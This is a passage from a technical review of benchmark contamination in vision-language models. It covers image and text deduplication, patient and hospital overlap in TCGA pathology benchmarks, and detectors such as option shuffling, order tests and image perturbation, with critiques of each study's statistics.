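In retrieval, photographs with an identical copy in LAION had an advantage of almost ten points, while those with only a near-identical copy had almost none. This fits memorisation better than the classification result does, because a different photograph of the same scene usually has a different caption. Ramos and colleagues repeated the test ten times, with 200 photographs each time, and found that results varied less for leaked images. They attribute this to the model's familiarity with the images. A simpler reason is that their overlap figures imply at most about 230 Flickr30k photographs have an identical copy in LAION, so the ten samples must have been almost the same.

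All three tests compare the same model's results on different images, so easy images can be mistaken for memorised ones. Wiedmann and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models trained with and without the flagged images, but their comparison doesn't show whether any gain came from memorised answers or useful practice.

### Requiring the text to match as well

DatologyAI, a company that selects and cleans training data, defines a leak more narrowly in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026). It removes a training document only if both the image and the text match a test item. This should avoid the two common false alarms: the same image with a new question, and a stock question such as "What is the title of this chart?" about a different image.

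The first stage resembles FineVision's search, with a threshold of 0.95, but takes its fingerprints from a network called DINOv2. The second stage splits the test item's question and answer into overlapping sequences of four words, or three if the text has fewer than ten words. It then calculates

containment = test sequences found in the training text / all test sequences

A training document counts as a leak if it contains at least 0.8 of the three-word sequences in a test question and its answer, although DatologyAI adjusted this threshold for some benchmarks. Suppose the test question for a photograph of a wheelchair is "How many wheelchairs are there?" and the answer is "One". Together, the question and answer have six words, which form four three-word sequences, the last being "are there one". A training document with the same photograph, question and answer contains all four and scores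 1. If its answer is "two" instead, it contains three of the four and scores 0.75, so it stays in the training data.

The formula divides only by the number of sequences in the test item, so extra text in a training document doesn't lower the score. A document can contain the test question and answer in the middle of a page of reasoning and still score 1. Dividing by the number of sequences in both texts would give the same match a low score.

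The rule still leaves in some information that could help a model answer test questions. For example, the wheelchair photograph would stay in the training data with its caption, which gives away the answer to a question about the racket but doesn't match the question's wording. Some benchmarks, such as those that ask a model to locate an object, have too little distinctive text to compare, so DatologyAI compared only their images, with a threshold of 0.995.

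DatologyAI checked its training data against 62 evaluations and removed 0.19% of the documents. It cleaned the data for both its main model and the comparison model, so leaks the method can find don't explain the difference between them. The method can't remove test questions that were already in the underlying language model's training data.

The 0.19% looks much better than FineVision's 1.02%, but the two figures measure different things:

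| | Fingerprint | Rule for a match | The rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedmann and colleagues | SSCD | image similarity of at least 0.95 | training images |
| Ramos and colleagues | CLIP | image similarity of at least 0.95, or 0.98 for identical images | test images |
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | DINOv2 | usually image similarity of at least 0.95 and matching text | training documents |

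Even the shared threshold of 0.95 can be stricter with one network than with another, because each network arranges pictures differently. The same two charts could have a similarity of 0.96 with one network's fingerprints and 0.85 with another's.

### A small share of the corpus can be most of a test

A training corpus is usually far larger than a test set, so an overlap that is a tiny share of the corpus can be a large share of the test set. For example, the OpenImages test set has about 125,000 images, and 10.67% of them, or about 13,300, have a match in LAION. If each matches one of LAION's 407 million images, the overlap is 0.003% of LAION.

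To convert one share into the other, we also need to know how many copies of each leaked item the corpus contains:

share of test set leaked = (share of corpus flagged × size of corpus) / (copies per leaked item × size of test set)

DatologyAI started from a corpus of about 10 million samples, so 0.19% is about 19,000 documents. The largest part, 0.071% or about 7,100 documents, matched VQAv2. If the test had 10,000 items and each of these documents matched a different one, 71% of the test would have leaked. If ten documents matched each leaked item, only 7.1% would have leaked. The share of the corpus is the same in both cases, so developers would also need to report how many distinct test items were matched.

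Ramos and colleagues recommend removing leaked images from the training data or, if that isn't possible, from the test set. If a model has already been trained on the public version of FineVision and retraining is too expensive, a tester can use the published fingerprints to find the affected test images and score the model on the others.

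## Pathology slides: the same patients in training and test data

Medical training and test data can overlap without sharing any image, so a fingerprint search for copied images can miss the overlap. A laboratory may cut several slices from one patient's tumour. If one slice is in the training data and another is in the test data, the images differ, but the patient, the diagnosis and usually the staining are the same.

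Pathology is especially prone to this overlap because most of its public training sets and benchmarks come from one archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) and National Human Genome Research Institute began it in 2006. According to NCI's *The Cancer Genome Atlas Program (TCGA)*, it covers over 20,000 samples of tumours and matching normal tissue from 33 types of cancer. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* that developers use TCGA because they need diagnostic slides, accompanying written reports and permission to redistribute both, and no other public archive offers all of this on a similar scale.

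Each slide's name shows where it came from. In TCGA-08-0244-01Z-00-DX1, "08" is the code of the site that submitted the tissue, "0244" identifies the patient and "DX1" identifies the slide. Anyone who keeps these names can check for shared patients without comparing the images.

### Eight training sets against four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues, at the University of Virginia and Merck, used the names to compare eight instruction-tuning sets with four benchmarks. For each pair they calculated

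patient overlap = test patients who also appear in training / all test patients

They calculated the same ratio for sites. The table gives the patient overlap for three of the training sets.

| Training set | SlideBench questions | SlideBench captions | WSI-VQA test part | WSI-Bench test part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-Bench training part | 92.3% | 90.2% | 100% | 83.1% |
| PathGen-1.6M | 94.3% | 94.1% | 90.7% | 70.8% |
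| SlideInstruction+ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 83.1% is the most surprising figure, because it comes from comparing two parts of the same dataset. Patient overlap can easily happen when developers split slides or questions at random. Suppose 80% of slides go into training. If a test patient has one other slide, it has an 80% chance of being in the training part. With two other slides, the chance that at least one is there rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

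A search for similar images might miss two slides from the same patient. Zhang and colleagues measured the similarity of such pairs with two pathology encoders, and the average was about 0.94 with CONCH and 0.90 with TITAN. Both averages are below the 0.95 threshold in FineVision's search, though that search used a different network.

The true overlap may be higher than the table shows. The audit covers only the instruction-tuning data, not the data used to train the image encoders, and it can't trace slides whose names have been removed.

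### Does the overlap raise scores?

Published SlideBench scores are mixed evidence that patient overlap inflates results. MLLM-HWSI scored 89.6% and WSI-LLaVA 82.5%, and each model's training data included 92.3% of the test patients. Zhang and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of inflated scores. But SlideChat scored 81.2% with no shared patients, while PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% with 94.3% of the test patients in its training data.

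Comparing results within one model avoids some of these differences. Zhang and colleagues ran WSI-LLaVA on SlideBench and separated questions about patients in its training data from "clean" ones.

| Questions | Leaked | Clean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 points |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 |
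| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 |

The four subsets are described as independent, but endometrial cancer appears in two of them. The microscopy and diagnosis rows together have 58 clean questions and 36 correct answers, the same totals as the two cancers combined. All four gaps therefore seem to come from the same 58 clean questions.

For those 58, the gap of 3.8 points has a standard error of about seven points, so it could easily be due to chance. One more correct answer among the 14 clean microscopy questions would have cut that row's gap from 7.5 points to 0.4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the gap is imprecise. The audit shows that the overlap is extensive but gives only weak evidence of how much it raises scores.

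### Recognising the hospital

WSI-VQA has no patients in common between its training and test sets, but every site in the test set also supplied training slides. This matters because hospitals differ in how they preserve tissue, how long they stain it and how they scan it.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which site had submitted a slide, separately for six types of cancer. The average AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network that used only clinical information about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients are unlikely to be the main explanation. Standardising the slides' colours lowered the AUC only a little, and it stayed above 0.85.

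A model can use this signature as a shortcut. If most patients at one hospital have a certain mutation, the model can learn to associate the mutation with that hospital's staining. It will then do well on other slides from the same hospital, even if it has learned nothing about what the mutation does to tissue.

To measure the effect, Howard and colleagues trained models to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, splitting the data in two ways. One split let slides from the same site appear in both training and test data, and the other kept all of a site's slides in one or the other. Keeping sites together lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics that the models could predict with mixed sites, 20 were no longer detectable when sites were kept together.

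The drop varied widely around the average, so site overlap is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. For breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about the level of guessing. Predictions of tumour subtype and grade, which pathologists judge from the tissue, barely changed in most cases.

Newer encoders' features still reveal which site a slide came from. Using a simple classifier on these features, Zhang and colleagues identified the site with an AUC of 0.955 for CONCH and 0.980 for TITAN. These figures may partly reflect the type of cancer. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so recognising the cancer already rules out most codes. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem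 by testing each cancer type separately.

The same paper describes a partial remedy, which is to fine-tune encoders on matching pieces of tissue with different stains and scanners. It measures success with an index that looks at an image's nearest neighbours in the encoder's feature space:

robustness = same class, other hospital / (same class, other hospital + other class, same hospital)

An index of 1 means the hospital never outweighs the tissue class. Fine-tuning raised the index for all seven encoders tested, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The hospital still had some influence, so test designers can't rely on the encoder to remove it.

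### CleanSlide: separating patients and sites

Most of the same researchers then built CleanSlide, a benchmark of 148,654 multiple-choice questions about 9,985 TCGA slides, described in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). No patient or site code appears in more than one of its training, validation and test parts. According to the dataset page, *CleanSlide*, the slides' colours are not standardised because the split is meant to deal with the site signature.

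The questions come partly from older benchmarks, including WSI-Bench and SlideBench, and partly from patients' records and pathology reports. The group removed duplicate questions and rewrote many that gave away the answer. For example, they shortened the options when the correct one was the longest. Afterwards the correct option was the longest in 25% of questions, the rate expected by chance with four options, compared with 49% in WSI-Bench.

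A language model without the slides still gets 41% of the questions right, because some can be answered from a textbook. The sample question on the dataset page, for example, is about which feature is "typically observed" in glioblastoma, a brain tumour. Zhang and colleagues kept such questions but also scored models on two smaller sets. The "harder" set has 13,717 test questions for which the majority or plurality vote of three general models was wrong without the slide. The "hardest" set has 2,501 questions that seven models all got wrong without it.

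| Model | All 28,923 test questions | Harder, with slide | Harder, blank image | Hardest, with slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 55.2% | 26.6% | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| WSI-LLaVA | 54.0% | 46.6% | 43.4% | 30.8% |
| SlideChat | 62.0% | 44.7% | 41.0% | 8.8% |
| SlideChat, retrained on CleanSlide | 75.2% | 62.7% | 56.1% | 42.9% |
| PairSlide | 77.8% | 67.4% | 57.8% | 46.8% |

The group trained its own model, PairSlide, partly on pairs of slides from the same site and type of cancer but with opposite findings, such as tissue death in one and none in the other. For these pairs, the model can't infer the answer from the staining or the type of cancer.

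Giving the models the slide raised scores on the harder questions by only three to four points for WSI-LLaVA and the original SlideChat, compared with 9.6 for PairSlide. (The paper's abstract gives PairSlide's gain from image evidence as 15.29%, but that number comes from a formula that combines the gain with overall accuracy.) Qwen3-VL-32B helped select both smaller sets and SlideChat helped select the hardest one. This lowered their scores by removing questions they could answer without the slide, so SlideChat's 8.8% doesn't show that it is worse than WSI-LLaVA.

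PairSlide beats the original SlideChat by 15.8 points across all questions, but retraining SlideChat on CleanSlide closes 13.2 points of that gap. Most of the lead therefore probably comes from training on CleanSlide's kind of question. The split keeps test patients out of the training data only for models trained on CleanSlide's training set. WSI-LLaVA and the original SlideChat were trained on other TCGA collections, which may include CleanSlide's test patients, so Zhang and colleagues treat their scores as upper bounds.

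Two collections from outside TCGA provide a cleaner comparison because they share no patients or sites with the training sets in the audit. On BCNB, which has 7,274 questions, PairSlide scored 59.0% and SlideChat 50.9%. On CPTAC, which has only 240 questions, they scored 57.6% and 42.5%. PairSlide still leads on both, but its scores are almost 20 points lower than on CleanSlide. Both the questions and the hospitals differ from CleanSlide's, so these results can't show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar slides.

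CleanSlide may not separate hospitals completely, either. A hospital that submitted both breast and lung tumours would have two site codes. Unless the group merged such codes, the hospital's breast slides could be in the training data and its lung slides in the test data. Splitting by institution name would prevent this.

### Testing for a memorised order

Zhang and colleagues could look up which slides were in each training set. When the training data are unknown, researchers have to look for signs of leakage in the model's behaviour. In June 2026, Xu, Wu and Ryu tried this in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, testing four open models on SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD.

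An initial image search against 1.85 million figures from medical papers flagged 19.8% of SLAKE's images with one network and 4.2% with another. But a side-by-side check of all 20 flagged images and their matches found at most one that was the same picture. The other 19 showed the same view of a different patient, such as a chest X-ray from the front. Image similarity can mislead in both directions, since scans of two people may look more alike than two slides from one tumour.

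Their order test relies on the fact that a public benchmark is a file with its questions in a fixed order. A model that has never seen the file should have no preference for that order. A model that trained on it may find the published order more probable than a shuffled one. The test compares the published order with 10,000 random shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the published order) / 10,001

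If only four shuffles score that high, p is 5/10,001, or 0.0005. Such a result would be very unlikely if the order made no difference.

Two of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark had a p-value below 0.01: Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE (0.0005) and LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA (0.002). To check these results, Xu and colleagues ran the test on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two older general models with no known training on medical questions.

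On PathVQA, BLIP-2 had a p-value of 0.0016, about the same as LLaVA-OneVision. Xu and colleagues concluded that the order of the questions in the file caused this, not memorisation. PathVQA groups questions by the slide they came from, so similar questions are together and a model's easy and hard questions can cluster. When Xu and colleagues sorted the questions by a scrambled version of their identifiers, the effect disappeared for both models.

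They consider the SLAKE result a genuine warning sign because neither older model showed the effect there. But on PathVQA, BLIP-2 showed the artefact and InstructBLIP did not, so an artefact can affect some models and not others. The two negative results therefore can't rule one out for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE. Sorting by scrambled identifiers can't distinguish a memorised order from an accidental pattern either, since it would remove both.

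The shuffling method adds to the doubt, because Xu and colleagues saved one score per question and reshuffled those scores without running the model again. This can detect patterns in where the easy questions fall, but it can't directly measure whether a model predicts a question better after the one that precedes it in the file. Some results also point strongly in the opposite direction, such as InstructBLIP's p of 1.000 on PathVQA, which means that practically every shuffle scored at least as high as the published order. Unless there were many ties, a p that high is as unlikely to arise by chance as one near zero, and memorisation wouldn't explain it.

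### Choosing what to keep together

These problems are easier to prevent than to detect afterwards. Before splitting a dataset, its creators need to decide which unit must stay on one side, and then assign whole units to training or testing. The right unit depends on the claim they want to test:

- **Image:** if a model should handle new pictures, all questions about one picture belong together. The published split of NaturalBench, a set of paired photographs, has 406 images in both training and test data.
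- **Patient:** if it should handle new patients, all their slides and scans belong together.
- **Site:** if it should work at a new hospital, all of that hospital's patients belong together.
- **Document:** if questions come from reports or textbooks, all questions from one source belong together, even when their wording and pictures differ.

Splitting data by larger units, such as hospitals, makes a stricter test, but the groups are harder to balance. When Howard and colleagues studied one genetic feature of colorectal cancer, they kept all patients from the same site in the same group. They used an optimisation method to balance their three groups, but one still ended up with over three quarters of the patients because a single site had supplied most of the usable samples.

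Dataset creators also have to record which patient or slide each image came from when they collect the data. Quilt-1M and OpenPath, two large sets of pathology images from the web, have no standard patient or slide identifiers, so Zhang and colleagues had to leave them out of their audit.

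## Detecting leaked test questions in a finished model

A search like FineVision's requires access to the training data. Without that access, researchers have to judge from a model's answers whether it was trained on the test questions.

### Scores without the image

If a model correctly answers a question about a picture it can't see, it guessed, didn't need the picture, or saw the question in training. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduces MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions built around this idea.

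The group gave 22 language models the text of six benchmarks without the images. Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% on MMMU, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. On 57.2% of ScienceQA questions, at least six of the eight most capable models answered correctly. If all eight guessed independently among four options, this would happen on 0.4% of questions.

Some questions needed only general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" Others contained the answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Another question did require the picture, but 16 of the 22 models answered it correctly, which the group attributed to a leak.

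To build MMStar, the group started with 22,401 questions and dropped any that more than two of the eight models answered correctly. Three experts then chose 1,500 of the remaining 11,607. This filter removes both leaked and guessable questions without distinguishing between them. It can also remove good questions, because if all eight models guessed at random, three or more would be right on about a third of four-option questions.

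The group also defined two measures, one for what a model gains from seeing the image and one for apparent leakage:

multi-modal gain = score with images − score without images

multi-modal leakage = score without images − score of the underlying language model (or 0 if this is negative)

One way to check for leaked questions is to compare the finished model with its underlying language model, which hasn't yet trained on images, using only the text of the questions. If the finished model scores higher, the extra points may come from test questions in the multimodal training data. For example, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without, while its language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7% without images. Sphinx-X-MoE's gain from images is therefore 1.2 points, and its leakage, the difference between the two text-only scores, is 17.9 points.

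However, a language model can also do badly because it declines to answer or answers in the wrong form. Mixtral's score on MMMU rose to 35.1% when the prompt included two solved examples, which would cut Sphinx-X-MoE's leakage to 8.5 points. The highest leakage on MMStar itself, Monkey-Chat's 17.6 points, is almost certainly an effect of answer format. Without images, Monkey-Chat scored 24.8%, about the same as guessing (24.6%), while its language model scored only 7.2%.

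### MM-Detect: shuffled options and hidden words

*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents MM-Detect, a method that keeps the image and changes the text in ways that shouldn't matter to a model that understands the question. It has one version for multiple-choice questions and another for captions.

For multiple-choice questions, researchers ask the original question, then shuffle the options so that the right answer has a different letter, and ask again. A model that has memorised "(b)" will now be wrong. For captions, they translate each caption into Chinese and back to reword it. They then hide important words in both versions, give the model the picture, and ask it to fill in the missing words. A model that has memorised the original caption should do better on the original wording.

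In both cases the main result is

change = score after − score before

A clearly negative change suggests a leak. Song and colleagues also report the share of items that a model got right before the change and wrong after it, which they treat as a sign that individual items leaked. But a model that guesses among four options will do this on about 19% of items (0.25 × 0.75). On MMStar, fuyu-8b had the highest share, 17.7%, but it scored only 28.2% and was probably guessing most of the time.

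To check the method, Song and colleagues trained copies of LLaVA-1.5 with 1,340 ScienceQA test questions added to the training data. This raised the score from 61.4% to about 70%. Shuffling the answer options then lowered it by 2.1 to 3.4 points, but barely changed the clean model's score. On average, the leak added 9.0 points before shuffling and 5.9 after, so about two thirds of the inflation remained. The models had evidently learned more than the letter of the correct answer, and the drop from shuffling greatly understates how much the leak helped.

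They then tested 12 models whose exposure they didn't know. The table shows the change in points for six of them.

| Model | ScienceQA training part | ScienceQA test part | MMStar | COCO captions | NoCaps | Vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.3 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −2.7 | +0.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o | +0.1 | +0.6 | +1.9 | −3.7 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −2.2 | +0.8 | −5.3 |
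| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −1.1 | +1.3 | +2.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.7 |
| Phi-3-vision | −0.1 | +0.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | −3.6 | −5.7 |
| Yi-VL-6B | +1.3 | +1.8 | +5.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.9 |

Song and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that contamination is widespread, especially in proprietary models and older benchmarks. They count any drop of 0.2 points or more on multiple-choice questions as at least a minor leak, but the standard error of these changes is typically about one point. Claude's drop of 5.3 points is too large to be chance, but it was on ScienceQA's training set, which developers are free to use.

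Yi-VL's score on MMStar rose by 5.2 points after the answer options were shuffled, which a leak can't explain. A preference for certain letters could explain it, because shuffling changes how often each letter is correct. The same preference could lower another model's score. Song and colleagues included Vintage, a set of captioned artworks, as one of two recent datasets for contrast, but the largest drops in the caption tests were on Vintage.

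### Which stage of training did the leak come from?

A test question can leak into the text used to train the language model or into the image-and-text data used later. To look for text leaks, Song and colleagues gave six language models 1,000 MMStar questions without the images and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They took correct answers as a sign that the question was in the model's training text. Scores ranged from 3.4% for Yi-6B to 25.6% for LLaMA2-7B.

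LLaMA2's score is about what guessing would give, so it may not have followed the instruction to say when it didn't know the answer. Song and colleagues also report that models built on more contaminated language models show more leakage, but the correlation across these six pairs is only about 0.4, which is weak evidence with so few models.

For the multimodal stage, they compared published lists of training data with three benchmarks. Models with known or possible overlap typically showed larger drops. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5, and the change on COCO's validation captions was −3.2 when the training data included its COCO captions and −0.6 when it didn't. But the published LLaVA-1.5, which should have had the same captions in its training data, also got −0.6. The method can therefore fail to detect data that a model was trained on.

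### Contaminating models on purpose

Park, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, compared several detectors on models they had contaminated themselves. They trained LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the images, questions and answers of MMStar or RealWorldQA for one, two or three passes. In some runs they updated all the weights, and in others only part of the model or a small set of added weights (LoRA).

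They set three requirements for a detector:

- **Practicality:** it uses only the model's answers, without a clean copy of the model or any knowledge of its training data.
- **Reliability:** it catches contaminated models however they were trained.
- **Consistency:** its signal grows with the number of times the model saw the test items, which is the number of copies in the data multiplied by the number of passes.

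The table shows how many of six contaminated versions of LLaVA-1.5 each detector caught. Three had been trained with LoRA and three by ordinary tuning.

| Detector | Sign of a leak | Needs a clean copy? | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the image | higher score than the clean copy's | yes | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| CircularEval: rotating the options and requiring the right answer every time | larger drop than the clean copy's | yes | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
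| Choice confusion: replacing the wrong options with answers to unrelated questions | lower score, although the question is now easier | no | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Changing the picture (Park and colleagues' method) | lower score | no | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Removing the image failed to detect leakage in a model that had made three training passes over MMStar. Its score without images fell from 19.4% to 8.7%, far below guessing, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers. In one of the cases CircularEval missed, the model scored 55.6% when it had to be right in every rotation of the answer options but 54.3% on the original order alone, which should be impossible if the original order is one of the rotations. The order test that Xu, Wu and Ryu ran on medical benchmarks also failed here, giving LLaVA-1.5 a p-value of about 0.93 after three passes over RealWorldQA.

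### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

Park and colleagues keep the wording of the question but change the picture and the right answer. One RealWorldQA item shows a road and asks "What is the speed limit on this road?", with the options 25, 35 and 45. The sign says 35. They change the item as follows:

1. Choose another option at random as the new right answer, in this case 45.
2. Have GPT-4o write a detailed description of a similar scene in which 45 is correct.
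3. Have an image generator draw that scene along the outlines of the original photograph, so that the road looks much the same.
4. Discard the item if a person can't answer the question unambiguously from the new picture.

A model that reads the sign will answer 45, while one that has memorised the original item is likely to answer 35. Park and colleagues classify a model as contaminated if it scores lower on the changed items than on the originals. After the manual check, 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 items and 495 of MMStar's 1,500 remained.

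The next table gives scores on the original items and then on the changed ones for models with all their weights updated.

| Model and benchmark | Before contamination | After one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, RealWorldQA | 52.1 → 56.4 | 56.4 → 54.3 | 70.2 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, RealWorldQA | 70.5 → 71.4 | 74.8 → 39.1 | 87.5 → 40.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMStar | 37.8 → 69.3 | 41.8 → 33.3 | 50.7 → 37.0 |
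| Qwen2-VL, MMStar | 62.0 → 78.2 | 71.3 → 47.3 | 96.8 → 44.0 |

Both clean models scored higher on the changed items, and every contaminated model scored lower. The drop usually grew with more passes, but Qwen2-VL's drop on RealWorldQA was 35.7 points after one pass, 32.3 after two and 47.1 after three.

Real leaks are rarely exact copies of a single benchmark. Park and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o reword each question, kept the version that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original, and trained models on the reworded questions. In another experiment, they mixed MMStar and RealWorldQA with four other benchmarks (MathVista, MMMU, MMBench and CV-Bench), for a total of 11,280 items. The table gives the drop in points after one and three training passes, again with all weights updated.

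| Model and benchmark | Exact copies | Reworded questions | Mixture of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, RealWorldQA | 2.0, 18.2 | 2.3, 13.9 | 8.2, 21.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, RealWorldQA | 35.7, 47.1 | 23.6, 34.8 | 28.6, 42.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMStar | 8.5, 13.7 | 1.6, 4.8 | 1.8, 36.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, MMStar | 24.0, 52.7 | 16.6, 41.6 | 23.0, 38.0 |

The results for reworded questions matter because a search for matching text would miss most of these leaks. The mixture is a less demanding test than it looks, because MMStar took its questions from six older benchmarks, including MathVista, MMMU and MMBench, and some of them probably occur twice in the mixture. Park and colleagues describe the mixture's signal as weaker because MMStar makes up only 13.3% of the data, but after three passes LLaVA-1.5 scored 81.8% on the original MMStar items, compared with 50.7% when it had trained on MMStar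 alone. The larger mixture also meant more training steps, which may account for some of the difference.

### What the drop measures

Repeated training on a small set of questions may have made LLaVA-1.5 worse at reading pictures in general, so memorised answers may not be the only cause of these drops. After one pass over MMStar, the model's score rose by only 4 points on the original items but fell by 36 on the changed ones. After one pass over the mixture, it scored 32.2% on the original items, lower than before contamination, and the method still flagged the model. Training another copy on the same number of similar questions from outside the test would show how much of the drop comes from a general decline.

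A threshold of zero also suits some benchmarks better than others. Clean Qwen2-VL gained only 0.9 points on the changed RealWorldQA items, or four questions out of 440, so a clean model could easily fall below zero by chance. On MMStar, clean LLaVA-1.5 gained 31.5 points because the changed pictures often show the relevant detail more clearly. A leak there would have to cancel this whole gain before the method flagged it. A better threshold would depend on how much easier the changed items are, but measuring that requires clean models, and the method is meant to work without them.

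The signal was weakest in the most realistic experiment, in which Park and colleagues mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples and trained for one pass. The model scored 51.8% on the original items, almost the same as the clean model, and the drop was 1.8 points, or eight questions, which is small enough to be chance. The result also suggests that seeing the test questions once among hundreds of thousands of other examples may not inflate a score much.

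Captioning is harder to check than multiple choice. Park and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on captions for 500 generated images, then had GPT-4o judge its descriptions of those images and of altered versions. The method missed three of the 12 contaminated models, all of which had been trained for a single pass. They tested real photographs with NaturalBench, which pairs images that have different answers to the same question. A clean LLaVA-1.5 scored about 66% on both halves. After three training passes over one half, with all weights updated, the model scored 98.6% on that half and 52.7% on the other, so the effect doesn't depend on generated images.

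### Leaked or merely guessable?

Park and colleagues' method works only if the answer depends on the picture. A question about the capital of Nebraska, for example, has the same answer however the map is redrawn. In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) examined how many benchmarks have this property. They tested three Cambrian-1 models on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks and took a majority vote of the models' answers. They replaced each image with one from another item to test reliance on text, and replaced the question but kept the answer options to test reliance on images. They used swapped images rather than blank ones because a blank image is an unusual input that can make a model behave unpredictably.

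| Benchmark | Normal | Right question, wrong image | Right image, wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| MMMU | 45% | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| MMBench (Chinese version) | 80% | 34% | 70% | 28% |
| AI2D | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |

Only four of the 23 benchmarks (POPE, MME, V* and a set made from COCO) mostly required both the image and the question. Even in the COCO set, the models got 54% of questions about relative location right when given the wrong image, compared with 32% when both the image and the question were wrong. On MMBench they usually found the right answer without knowing the question, presumably because only one option fitted the picture. Madaan and colleagues treat this as a shortcut, which it is if the benchmark is meant to test reasoning about questions. But it is a different failing from ignoring the image, because the model still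 has to recognise what is in the picture.

More recent models can answer even more questions without the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 66.7% on AI2D and 51.2% on MMMU from the text alone. *MMGist* attributes this to general knowledge and questions that hint at their answers, but the models could also have memorised some answers, since both benchmarks had been public for years.

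Training a language model on the test itself can reveal guessable questions without relying on the memory of a model that may be contaminated. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes training a model on the text of some test questions and scoring it on the others, so any improvement must come from patterns the questions share. This raised a small model's score without images by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates. The model learned little on MMMU, although GPT-4o gets 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without images. GPT-4o must therefore be using general knowledge, clues within individual questions or memorised answers, which the method can't distinguish.

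The wording of the prompt also affects the score. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 generally scored higher when the image was missing without comment than when the prompt said it was missing and asked for a guess. A low score under the second prompt therefore doesn't prove that a question needs its image. Repeating the test helps to rule out luck. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without images solved 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four every time. Those four deserve a closer look, although the model may have solved them consistently because they are easy rather than because they leaked.

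### From one benchmark to a whole suite

A clean result on one benchmark is weak evidence that the others in a suite are clean. When Xu and colleagues audited medical benchmarks, the order test flagged all five newer models on a public copy of OmniMedVQA but none on VQA-RAD. Two other detectors, which look for answers that are unusually predictable for a model, seemed to show leaks on SLAKE, but they gave the same signals for BLIP-2, an older model that had probably never seen medical test questions. Running each detector on such a model is a useful check against false positives for every benchmark in a suite.

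Averaging over the suite can hide a leak. Suppose a suite has 400 tasks and a model has memorised 20 of them. On the changed versions, its score falls by 50 points on those 20 tasks and rises by 4 points on the other 380 because the new pictures are clearer. The average change is (380 × 4 − 20 × 50) / 400, or +1.3 points, so the model passes.

Testing each task separately avoids this but creates false alarms. If 400 clean tasks were tested at the usual 5% threshold, about 20 would look contaminated. Xu and colleagues allowed for this in their 27 order tests. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 1%, each p-value has to be below 0.01/27, or 0.00037, and even their Qwen2.5-VL result on SLAKE (0.0005) is too high. With about 16 items per task, as in MEGA-Bench, only a very large drop could meet such a strict threshold. Grouping tasks by source dataset would give each test more items,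 and it makes sense because a leak often involves a whole dataset.

None of these methods is designed to detect task leakage. A model that has trained on thousands of other road signs will read the changed speed limit correctly and pass Park and colleagues' test, even if its developer describes sign reading as an unseen task.

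## Two 2026 experiments that withhold task formats or concepts from training

In 2026, two groups tested models on different kinds of novelty by choosing what to leave out of their training data. DatologyAI scored models on benchmarks that it hadn't used to design their training data, including one that often shows several pictures at once. A group from Oxford and Toronto removed certain objects, such as zebras, from a model's training data and checked whether the model could still name them.

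### Changing only the training data

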